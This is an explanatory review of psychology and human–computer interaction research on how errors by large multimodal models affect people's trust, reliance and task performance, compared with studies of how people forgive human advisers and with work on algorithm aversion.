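# How errors by large multimodal models affect people's trust, reliance and performance, compared with how people tolerate each other's errors

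## Trust, reliance and performance, and how an error affects each

A large multimodal model is an AI model that takes in and produces more than one kind of content, such as text, images and speech. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are examples. People ask these models for advice, drafts, descriptions of photographs and working software. The results are often usable, but sometimes they are wrong, and often nobody is there to point out the error. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study whether such errors make people trust the model less, stop following its advice or do worse work, and whether people would judge another person as harshly for the same mistake. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that use only text, where the model is usually called a large language model, or LLM.

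### What the errors look like

The simplest kind of error is a false statement. *All evaluations*, a comparison page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a test of factual recall across economically important fields. The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly. It gets some of the rest wrong and declines to guess on others.

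Models also misread images. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 picture questions that ordinary people answer easily, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested, but even with three attempts at each question it solved only 65.6% of them, and 27.5% of those that involved counting. The team had removed questions that models already handled well, so these figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts thousands of failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks. With still images, the models most often misread which way something was facing or misidentified an object or person (about 18% of failures each). In another 15%, they took two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space. Such errors can have serious consequences. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test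 on Indian outpatient prescriptions, GPT-5.6 invented about three entries per run, a third of them in the tier that covers medicines.

A model that draws may produce a faulty diagram. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that makes project-planning charts, and the tool failed when its chart did not match the user's sketch. When a model writes software, its errors are harder to notice if the code still runs, because no crash alerts the programmer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models programming requests that nobody could fulfil, for instance because a component did not exist. In 21% of the cases in which a model made something up, the program ran without an error message and was wrong only in what it claimed to do.

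Earlier research on trust in algorithms mostly used simpler tools, often a fixed statistical formula that turned a few facts about a case into a forecast. Such a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, and it can err only by giving a number that is too high or too low. People have more trouble learning what a multimodal model's mistakes are like. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that LLMs present invented content in the same fluent and confident language as fact, so readers can't tell the two apart by the wording. The mistakes can also change from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the part of a model's error that recurs on every attempt from the part that changes at random, and finds that the random share grows the longer a model reasons or acts.

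How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. Models fail at some tasks people find easy, such as counting the letters in a common word, and succeed at others people find hard, a pattern Anthis and colleagues call a "jagged frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that a small change in phrasing or formatting can determine whether a model succeeds. Someone who has watched a formula make fifty forecasts knows roughly how far off the next one will be, but they would probably learn less from fifty answers by a multimodal model, at least about tasks unlike those fifty.

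### Trust and reliance

Trust here means what a person believes or says about how far one can depend on an adviser. This is close to Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as an attitude about whether an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose, which *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes as the dominant definition. Reliance is how far the person actually follows or uses the adviser's output. The two can differ for mundane reasons, as when a tired employee with a deadline follows a system they have little faith in.

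Over-reliance means following a wrong output, such as when a programmer accepts code with a security hole. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output that would have helped, such as when a programmer deletes a correct fix. Calibration is how closely a person's estimate of an adviser's reliability matches its actual reliability.

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of these scales, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form, and reports that scores on the short form predict whether people intend to rely on a system. The review also warns that a high or low score does not by itself show good judgment, since a low score is sensible if the system is bad.

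Reliance takes more ingenuity to measure. Where the answer is a number, the standard tool is the weight of advice. The participant makes a first estimate, hears the adviser's, and then gives a final one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* illustrates the weight of advice with someone who guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, is told 500 and settles on 450. They moved 50 km of the 100 km towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People typically moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when the description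 was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when a final answer overshoots the advice, researchers normally cap the value at 1. A more serious problem is that averages hide how individuals behave. Love and colleagues note that a mean of 0.3 could come from a person who ignores the adviser 70% of the time and adopts its answer whole the other 30%. So if the average falls after an error, everybody may have become slightly more sceptical, or a few people may have stopped using the advice altogether.

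When people choose between two options, their answer can't be averaged with the adviser's, so researchers count how often people agree with the adviser or, better, how often they drop their own first answer for the adviser's. Agreement alone overstates reliance because some people would have given the same answer anyway. For drafts and code, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the user's text with the finished version to see how much of the model's output remains. This measures how much the user relied on the model, but not whether that reliance was warranted.

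Anthis and colleagues measured how much people would pay to use the diagram tool after seeing it fail. They showed 577 US adults ten of the tool's attempts, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if the diagram came out right. The software drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price rather than the bid. Bidding low could not reduce the price and risked losing a worthwhile chance, so the best bid was what the chance was worth to the bidder. Mean bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Had people expected the same failure rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Their actual bids were well below this benchmark after one error, but fell less steeply as errors increased. This is not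 a clean test of calibration, because participants had to write the instructions to the tool and may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's.

Ratings and behaviour often disagree when a study collects both. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, after a chat with an LLM, a chat with another participant, or no advice. Participants rated the LLM as far more trustworthy than the human adviser (a gap of 0.92 standard deviations), but average gifts did not differ significantly: £25.80 after LLM advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. This may be partly because the LLM and the human advisers suggested nearly the same sum when they named one.

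The mismatch can also run the other way. An error can make people say they are unlikely to follow a model's advice but barely change how often they follow it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an LLM. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four, and the students saw the correct answer every time. On the fifth question, the model still persuaded 61% of them to adopt its position. Afterwards, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Each student had been especially unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the result is less surprising than it first looks, though still well above chance. *Enhancing Understanding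 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a looser version of this pattern. People's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at only 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendation, which leaves over four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

### The four cases

Performance is the accuracy and quality of the finished work and the time it took, whoever produced each part. Experiments most often measure it as the share of final decisions that are correct, which 16 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) report. It depends on how often users rely on the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

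Take 100 questions with two options each, on which the model is right 80 times. A user follows 72 of the right answers and rejects 6 of the wrong ones. Every output then falls into one of four cases:

| | Model right (80) | Model wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User follows | 72: correct result | 14: over-reliance |
| User rejects | 8: under-reliance | 6: error caught |

Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, and the user scores 72 + 6 = 78. Always following the model would have scored 80. The user has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, following 90% of the right answers and only 70% of the wrong ones. But right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so rejecting even 10% of the right answers loses 8 points, more than the 6 gained by rejecting 30% of the wrong ones.

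Now suppose that a few glaring mistakes make the user warier, and that on the next 100 questions they follow 64 of the right answers and reject 9 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance falls from 14 cases to 11, but the score also falls, to 73. If the user had rejected those 9 wrong answers while still following 72 right ones, the score would have been 81. Extra suspicion improves the score only if it makes the user reject more additional wrong answers than right ones, and neither lower trust nor ordinary calibration ensures that. The user may know that the model is right four times in five without knowing which 20 answers to doubt. This is why *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

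The arithmetic counts all mistakes as equally harmful, but often they are not. If following a wrong answer does over a third more harm than rejecting a right one, the original user with 78 does less harm overall than someone who always follows. A difference that large seems quite likely with prescriptions. Catching an error is worth less in open-ended work than it is here, because a person who throws out a wrong paragraph still has to write a correct one.

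*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the example. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 based on the photographs and specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overruled right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, depending on how much of the model's reasoning they could see, but they would have reached 75% by always following the advice. The group that saw the most reasoning did best by following more of both the right and the wrong advice, rather than by judging the advice better. This raised its accuracy because most of the advice was right.

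One limitation is that participants saw the advice before committing to an answer, so some who seemed to follow it may have reached the same answer on their own. Most of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed avoid this problem by asking for an answer before showing the advice, which splits the four cases into eight.

A single error can therefore reduce performance twice, once if the user follows it and again if it makes them reject correct answers later. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger in practice. One view is that people punish machines for errors they would forgive in a person, and so reject good advice. A second is that people mostly follow the errors or never notice them. A third is that people adjust roughly as the evidence warrants, provided they see it. These views differ on whether people hold the same mistake against an AI adviser more than a human one, and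 on whether users can spot wrong answers. They also differ on which errors do lasting damage, whether trust recovers, and whether feedback or better design can help people match their reliance to how reliable the system is. Estimates of how much time and quality people lose to unreliable output also vary widely.

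## How people respond to the mistakes of other people

We need to know how people judge each other before we can say that they judge machines too harshly or too leniently. Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how people respond to honest advisers who are sometimes wrong, and to others who cheat or lie and then want to be trusted again.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Most studies of advice use the procedure for measuring the weight of advice, in which a participant, called the judge, answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer and then answers again. In some versions, but not all, the researchers then reveal the correct answer. By repeating this over many questions with the same adviser, researchers can see how the weight of advice changes as the adviser gets things right and wrong.

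Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger attribute this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. People also quickly formed an impression of each adviser and then revised it unevenly, which suggests that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain.

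So people resist human advice to some extent even before the adviser has made a mistake. This fits the finding by Bailey and colleagues that judges moved an average of 37% of the way toward the advice when the adviser was described neutrally, since a judge who is no better than the adviser would usually do best by moving halfway. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends this habit on the grounds that, although participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, trusting the wrong person in everyday life can do great harm.

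Outside the laboratory, people often never learn whether advice was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people can still learn which advisers are more accurate. Their 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. They stated their confidence, heard one of four virtual advisers, each presented as a photograph with a voice, agree or disagree, and then answered again. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. The software adjusted the difficulty so that participants themselves were right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. In both groups, the more accurate advisers influenced participants more. The group without feedback also rated the more accurate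 advisers higher, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The likely explanation is that people use agreement as a clue. If the judge is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and their errors are unrelated, then on a two-option question

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with the 80% adviser on 62% of questions and with the 60% adviser on 54%. This difference is small, but the judge can tell the advisers apart more easily by focusing on the questions where the judge felt sure of the answer. A judge who is certain that the left box had more dots can be fairly certain that an adviser who chose the right box made a mistake.

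Agreement stops being a reliable sign of accuracy when judge and adviser make the same mistakes. In a second experiment with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, partly by repeating the participant's errors. Without feedback, people rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, but did not rate accurate advisers above inaccurate ones. Accuracy still had a small effect on how much the advice influenced them. With feedback, accuracy mattered more than agreement, but between two equally accurate advisers, people still put more trust in the one that agreed with them more often.

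A third experiment, with 48 people, matched the advisers on accuracy and on how often they agreed with participants. Without feedback, participants preferred an adviser who agreed with them mainly when they were already confident over one whose agreement did not depend on their confidence. With feedback, they rated the adviser who agreed mainly when they were confident below one who agreed mainly when they were unsure, and whose advice was therefore more informative.

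People sometimes seem to tolerate other people's errors when they have only failed to notice them. A colleague who shares their training and blind spots, for example, will seem reliable. Jones and colleagues note that people who receive advice sometimes adapt to the adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser is much less accurate than they are.

### Whether trust falls faster than it grows

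Researchers often cite *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) for the claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create. The paper argues that public conflicts over technological risks came from social changes that steadily destroy trust rather than from public ignorance. In a related survey, documented in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), people said whether each of 45 invented news events about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and by how much.

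The survey is a weak basis for a general law. Respondents rated each event as if it were the only one, so their answers are predictions about separate stories and don't show trust rising and falling over time. The results also depend very much on which events one compares. A radiation leak is bigger news than a month without one, and neither is much like a colleague's wrong guess.

Trust can also fall more after an error than it rises after a right answer without people being especially harsh about errors. Suppose someone expects an adviser to be right 80% of the time, and holds that view about as firmly as if they had seen four right answers and one wrong one. Another right answer raises the estimate to five out of six, or 83%. A wrong one lowers it to four out of six, or 67%. The error moves the estimate four times as far because it was more surprising. If the person had expected the adviser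 to be right only 20% of the time, a right answer would move the estimate four times as far as a wrong one. People often start out trusting strangers, so a sharp drop in trust after a first error may be what an unbiased learner would show.

Leong and Zaki (2017), in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, found that people reacted to advisers' errors less than they should have. In their first experiment, 26 participants watched three financial advisers, shown as photographs, predict whether an invented stock would rise or fall. The advisers were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Participants bet for or against each adviser before each of that adviser's 36 predictions, then saw the outcome. They bet for the best adviser on 84% of trials, the worst on 23%, and the middle one on 67%, although the middle adviser did no better than chance.

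Leong and Zaki explain the bets with a model in which people start out optimistic and partly explain away whatever contradicts their expectations. If a participant expects an adviser to be right 80% of the time, the model treats an error as 70% an error and 30% a correct prediction. It discounts the successes of an adviser with a poor reputation in the same way, which makes it hard for that adviser to regain trust. The excess betting disappeared when the researchers gave participants realistic expectations at the start, and increased when they passed on star ratings from an earlier group of participants.

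Real clients may behave similarly. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues ran an online experiment on financial advice and found that some people judged it by signals unrelated to its quality. They also found that people had some tendency to keep choosing the same adviser. Reputations seem to be hard to change in some cases and easy to damage in others, depending on what people expected at first.

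### Mistakes and lies

A tax accountant may understate a client's income because she doesn't know the tax code or because she means to cheat. The first is a failure of competence, the skills the job requires, and the second is a failure of integrity, adherence to principles that the person trusting her accepts. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* why people treat the two differently. Skilled people sometimes perform badly for lack of motivation or opportunity, so one poor performance is weak evidence of incompetence. But people tend to believe that an honest person never cheats, so they take a single act of cheating as proof of dishonesty. Later good behaviour doesn't do much to change their minds, because dishonest people also behave well when it benefits them or when somebody is watching.

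Kim and colleagues compared apology with denial in a study of 200 students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter told the applicant that her previous employer's staff had accused her of filing an incorrect return, either out of ignorance or on purpose. She either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. Apologising generally worked better when she was accused of ignorance, and denial worked better when she was accused of deliberate cheating. This held for ratings of her integrity, willingness to hire her and the responsibilities participants would give her, but not for ratings of her competence.

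A second study, with 444 students, added an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent, and most of the pattern remained. A denial that turned out to be false generally reduced trust in her. But when she was guilty of deliberate cheating, lying about it made almost no difference on most measures. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) reports a similar result for a company accused of corruption.

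The faulty tax return was the same in every version of the interview. Only the explanation for it differed, and this changed whether an apology or a denial restored more trust. Neither seems to have restored it fully. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the unproven accusation alone lowered every measure of trust, and ratings after either response in the first study were generally still below the pilot group's starting level.

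Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, followed trust over seven rounds of a game played for money. In each round, each of the 262 participants could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Money that was passed tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back. The researchers had fixed these amounts in advance at nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Half of the participants also received a written promise of $12 before each of the first two rounds, which the partner broke both times. Before the third round, some participants received a promise of $9 in every remaining round, some an apology, some both and some neither.

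After the selfish rounds, trust recovered fully only if the partner had not lied. Among participants who received no message before the third round, those who had been lied to were 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money in round six, and the researchers' estimate of the lasting gap was 37 points. The lies may not account for the whole gap. They had raised the share who passed the money in round two by 35 points, so more of the deceived participants had handed over money and got nothing back.

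Without earlier lies, the new promise raised passing by 58 points in the third round. The advantage then shrank as the others saw the $9 returns, and it eventually disappeared. After earlier lies, the same promise raised passing by only about 7 points at first. An apology alone had no clear effect, even without lies. It expressed regret but did not mention the future. The job applicant in Kim and colleagues' interview also said that she would not repeat the mistake, which may be why her apology had more effect.

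People regained trust in partners who had kept all $18, even though this was a selfish choice rather than a slip. The results complicate the idea that people never forgive a failure of integrity. But trust was easier to recover in the game than it often is in life, because participants saw what the partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their own money. Someone who stops asking a colleague for advice no longer sees when the colleague would have been right.

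### Why people excuse each other

These experiments suggest several reasons for leniency. People attribute a poor performance to effort or circumstance, and assume that the person could do better. They also consider intention, and a broken promise makes it hard to see a selfish act as a misunderstanding. People also expect each other to learn. Someone who apologizes for incompetence admits the fault but also signals that they will try not to repeat it, and the listener has reason to think they can succeed.

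Shared experience of the task probably makes people more forgiving of each other's mistakes, though none of these experiments isolates that effect. People who have tried to compare two boxes of dots in a sixth of a second know how easy it is to get it wrong. But the experience could also make them less forgiving. If judges learn from agreement in the way Pescetelli and Yeung propose, an adviser loses the most trust by disagreeing on questions the judge found easy.

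Finally, people can usually hold someone responsible for a mistake. The accountant in Kim and colleagues' study would have had a one-year contract that was renewed only if her annual review went well, so hiring her was a limited risk. Schweitzer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more when they can punish a partner who takes advantage of them. Being able to punish someone plausibly makes their honest errors easier to forgive too, but this is an inference from research on cooperation.

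So "people forgive people" is too simple a benchmark for machines. Whether people treat an AI adviser more harshly than a human will depend on which human the experimenters choose: a trusted colleague who slips once, a stranger with a poor record or someone who has lied. The way people treat each other is also not always a good standard. Leong and Zaki's participants kept backing an adviser who did no better than chance. If they had given up sooner on a machine with the same record, their judgment of the machine would have been harsher but more accurate.

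## The case that people punish a machine more than a person for the same mistake

Researchers have long suspected that people hold errors against machines more than against each other. The idea came from studies of automated aids, such as software that helps a soldier spot a target. The reasoning is that people expect each other to make occasional mistakes but expect a machine to work.

### Expecting a perfect machine

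Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students, who did a visual detection task and could rely on themselves, on an automated aid or on another person. Most preferred to rely on themselves. When asked, the students favoured the automated aid over the human one, but in practice they were more likely to neglect the automated aid. The researchers explain this mismatch by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that automation doesn't fail. On this account, a machine's mistakes stand out more than a person's because people don't expect them.

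*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students initially considered an automated aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students given that explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve it. The explanation therefore probably worked by making the errors less surprising, not by helping students tell a good aid from a bad one.

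### Betting on the worse forecaster

The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug this off, but many would be reluctant to use a satnav again if it had made the same error. They use "algorithm aversion" to mean the tendency to choose a human over a more accurate algorithm, and argue that seeing the algorithm err is one of its main causes.

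In Study 1, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about a real former student, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how well the student had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and saw the true answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true answers, a third saw both its own forecasts and the model's, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose to use either the model's forecasts or their own for all of the next ten students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

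The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers compared three ways of calculating the bonus. In Studies 3a and 3b, 410 and 1,036 people online instead ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. They began with ten practice forecasts, except that the control group had none and the model-only group made none of their own. Participants then bet on a single forecast, which paid $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 4 returned to the student task with 354 people, but the alternative to the model was a participant from Study 1.

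In every study, human forecasts had more error than the model's, by 15 to 29% in the student task and 90 to 97% in the airline task. The 741 people who saw both forecasters perform were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the share of people who bet on the human.

The size of the effect varied a good deal between studies. The reported test statistics give a rough estimate of the association between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was about 0.38 in Study 1, 0.23 in Study 4, and only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies, where the model's advantage was clearest. Among people who had seen the model do better, the effect was statistically significant in Study 3b but not in the smaller Study 3a. The researchers ran Study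 3b partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The stakes were also low. In Study 1, people would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves.

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares the control group's ratings with those of the group that saw only the forecaster being rated. The groups contain different people, so the table doesn't show how any one person's confidence changed.

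| | Model: unseen | Model: seen | Human: unseen | Human: seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Study 3a | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Study 3b | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Study 4 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing the model perform significantly lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. The lack of a significant drop for the human in Study 1 doesn't mean confidence was unchanged, since it was still 0.23 points lower, about two fifths of the model's drop. Participants gave their ratings after placing their bets, and some may have marked the model down to justify their choice.

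### Objections to the forecasting studies

In four of the five studies, the human forecaster was the participant. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people give their own opinion more weight than anyone else's advice, so the bets may show attachment to one's own judgment, not leniency towards people in general. Study 2 gives this reading some support. Participants who needed only to come within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than the others did. The easier target had made them more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model.

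Study 4 addressed this objection but only partly answered it. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it over a stranger, so self-regard can't be the whole explanation. However, participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than Study 1's participants had been to bet on it over themselves. Confidence ratings fell by 0.44 for the model and 0.32 for the stranger, a much smaller difference than in Study 1.

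Another problem is that people had to bet entirely on one forecaster. If someone is almost equally confident in both, a slight loss of confidence in one can flip the choice, which then looks like complete rejection in the results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues later tested letting people adjust the model's forecasts.

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, avoided the problem by measuring how far people used each piece of advice. Participants made 14 forecasts about an operating theatre, such as the average length of an operation, with advice from either a person or a computer. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received the same bad advice. Use of the computer's advice then fell significantly more than use of the person's. Participants did not use human advice more overall, so a general dislike of computers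 can't explain the difference. The study tests the claim better than most of the forecasting studies because the mistake was identical and the human adviser was someone other than the participant, though it covers only one mistake in one kind of task.

Before seeing either adviser err, people trusted the model more than the human in all four studies that measured this starting trust, so trust in the model had further to fall. In Study 1, people's expectations of the model also started too high. Those who hadn't seen it perform thought it would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, compared with 28% among those who had. The real figure was about 18%. Seeing the errors brought people closer to the truth, so those who think that people respond roughly as the evidence warrants see a larger fall of this kind as sensible learning.

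The bets are harder to justify. In Study 1, participants who had seen both forecasters estimated that the model would come within five percentiles 37% of the time and that they would do so 32% of the time, yet they were among the least likely to bet on the model. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. It seems that people would use the model only if they thought it was clearly better than the human.

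### The same mistake in a written scenario

Written scenarios let researchers keep the mistake the same and change only who made it. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, told participants about John, whose application for a job or a mortgage was wrongly rejected by either a human or an algorithm. They analysed answers from 709 people, all given on five-point scales.

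| | Human erred | Algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Negative feelings | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blame | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Accountability | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Forgiveness | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| Train the person / improve the algorithm | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Fire the person / stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |

People found the algorithm's error less acceptable than a person's and forgave it less, but they also blamed the algorithm less. All of these differences were statistically significant, and hardly any of them depended on how badly the error affected John or on whether he had wanted a job or a mortgage.

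The largest gap, almost a full point, is in the last row, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Firing a person takes away their income, while switching off a program harms nobody in the same way, so a participant could think equally badly of both decision-makers and still hesitate to fire the person. The differences in acceptance and feelings don't have this problem, but they are only about a fifth of a point. People's willingness to go on using the company did not differ significantly between the two versions.

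Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, asked whether people judge algorithms harshly because they are algorithms or because they are new. In their first study, 594 Americans read about a test of how a college selects its students. An admissions officer or an algorithm had to identify 30 applicants who would fail to graduate, and missed 16. Some participants read that human officers were the usual method, and others that algorithms were. In both versions, the usual method had been in place for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the system depended on it.

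When officers were the usual method, participants rated the algorithm's mistake 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the officer's identical mistake 4.23. After an officer had erred, 55% still recommended that the state use officers in future, but only 11% recommended algorithms after an algorithm had erred. When algorithms were the usual method, the ratings were closer, at 4.91 for the algorithm's mistake and 4.60 for the officer's. In that case, 19% recommended algorithms after an algorithm had erred, and 18% recommended officers after an officer had erred.

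A second study gave 605 people a story about a factory where the inspector missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. When humans were the usual method, 48% recommended the erring human and 6% the erring algorithm. When algorithms were the usual method, the preference reversed, with 31% recommending the erring algorithm and 7% the erring human.

People judged the algorithm's mistake more severely in both studies, whichever method was usual, so part of the harshness seems to be a reaction to machines. Their decision to drop the algorithm depended much more on whether it was the new method. Familiarity may not be the only reason, since participants had also read that the system depended on the usual method, which would make replacing it risky. Still, the results suggest that people will be slower to abandon an AI model over an error once using one is the normal way to do a job.

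### Why a machine's error might count for more

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists "asymmetrical forgiveness" as one of five mechanisms behind algorithm aversion. It can't be the only one, because some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants avoided the model without ever seeing it err. The term also doesn't explain why people forgive algorithms less than they forgive each other. Researchers have proposed several causes, but the evidence for them is uneven.

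The oldest explanation is that people expect perfection, but its two versions disagree about whether they expect it from the machine or the human. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect the machine to be perfect and feel let down when it isn't. Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1986 that people accept that an algorithm will err but prefer a human because they believe a human could get everything right. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly and expected to place 17 themselves. The model actually placed 6, and the participants placed 2. This fits the first version and counts against the second. In every condition, participants also thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

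There is also evidence against the first version, in which high expectations make an error worse. Renier and colleagues told some participants beforehand that such algorithms outperform humans and told others that they only match humans. The study found no difference in how acceptable the error was or how bad people felt about it. In Study 3b, even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, 55% of those who had seen it perform were willing to bet on it, against 63% of those who hadn't.

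A later proposal is that people care more about having a chance at a perfect answer than about a low average error. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reported nine studies with 4,820 participants, which found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between being off by 0 and by 2 feels bigger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12.

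Suppose the annoyance an error causes equals the square root of the error's size. An algorithm that is always off by 9 causes an annoyance of 3 every time. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half has a larger average error, 10, but causes an average annoyance of about 2.2. Someone who feels this way will choose the person even without any prejudice against machines.

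Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes experiments that tested this. When participants chose between two forecasting models with the same average performance, they preferred the one more likely to be perfect or nearly perfect, even though it was also more likely to be far off. In other experiments, participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the outcome became harder to predict, more participants chose their own predictions, although exact hits became rarer for any forecaster. They did this even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought they had the better chance of being exactly right.

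This explains why people might reject a steady formula, but it is not strictly a penalty for being a machine, since people should reject a steady human forecaster too. It may also apply less to multimodal models, whose results are sometimes excellent and sometimes absurd. A person who likes an erratic forecaster might also tolerate an erratic chatbot, although these experiments didn't test chatbots.

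People may also judge human and algorithmic advisers by different standards. In another of Dietvorst's experiments, also reported by Chicago Booth, participants who had heard that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stayed with human forecasting, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. This fits Tariq and colleagues' finding that the newcomer suffers most from an error.

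People who believe that machines don't learn would have a reason to forgive only the human, because someone who learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. In four of the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the human and the model on a five-point scale, where 3 meant they were equal and 5 meant the human was much better. People rated the human higher on learning from mistakes (3.7 to 3.9) and on getting better with practice (3.6 to 3.9). These questions were exploratory, and the researchers did not show that people who believed more strongly that machines don't learn were more likely to abandon the model.

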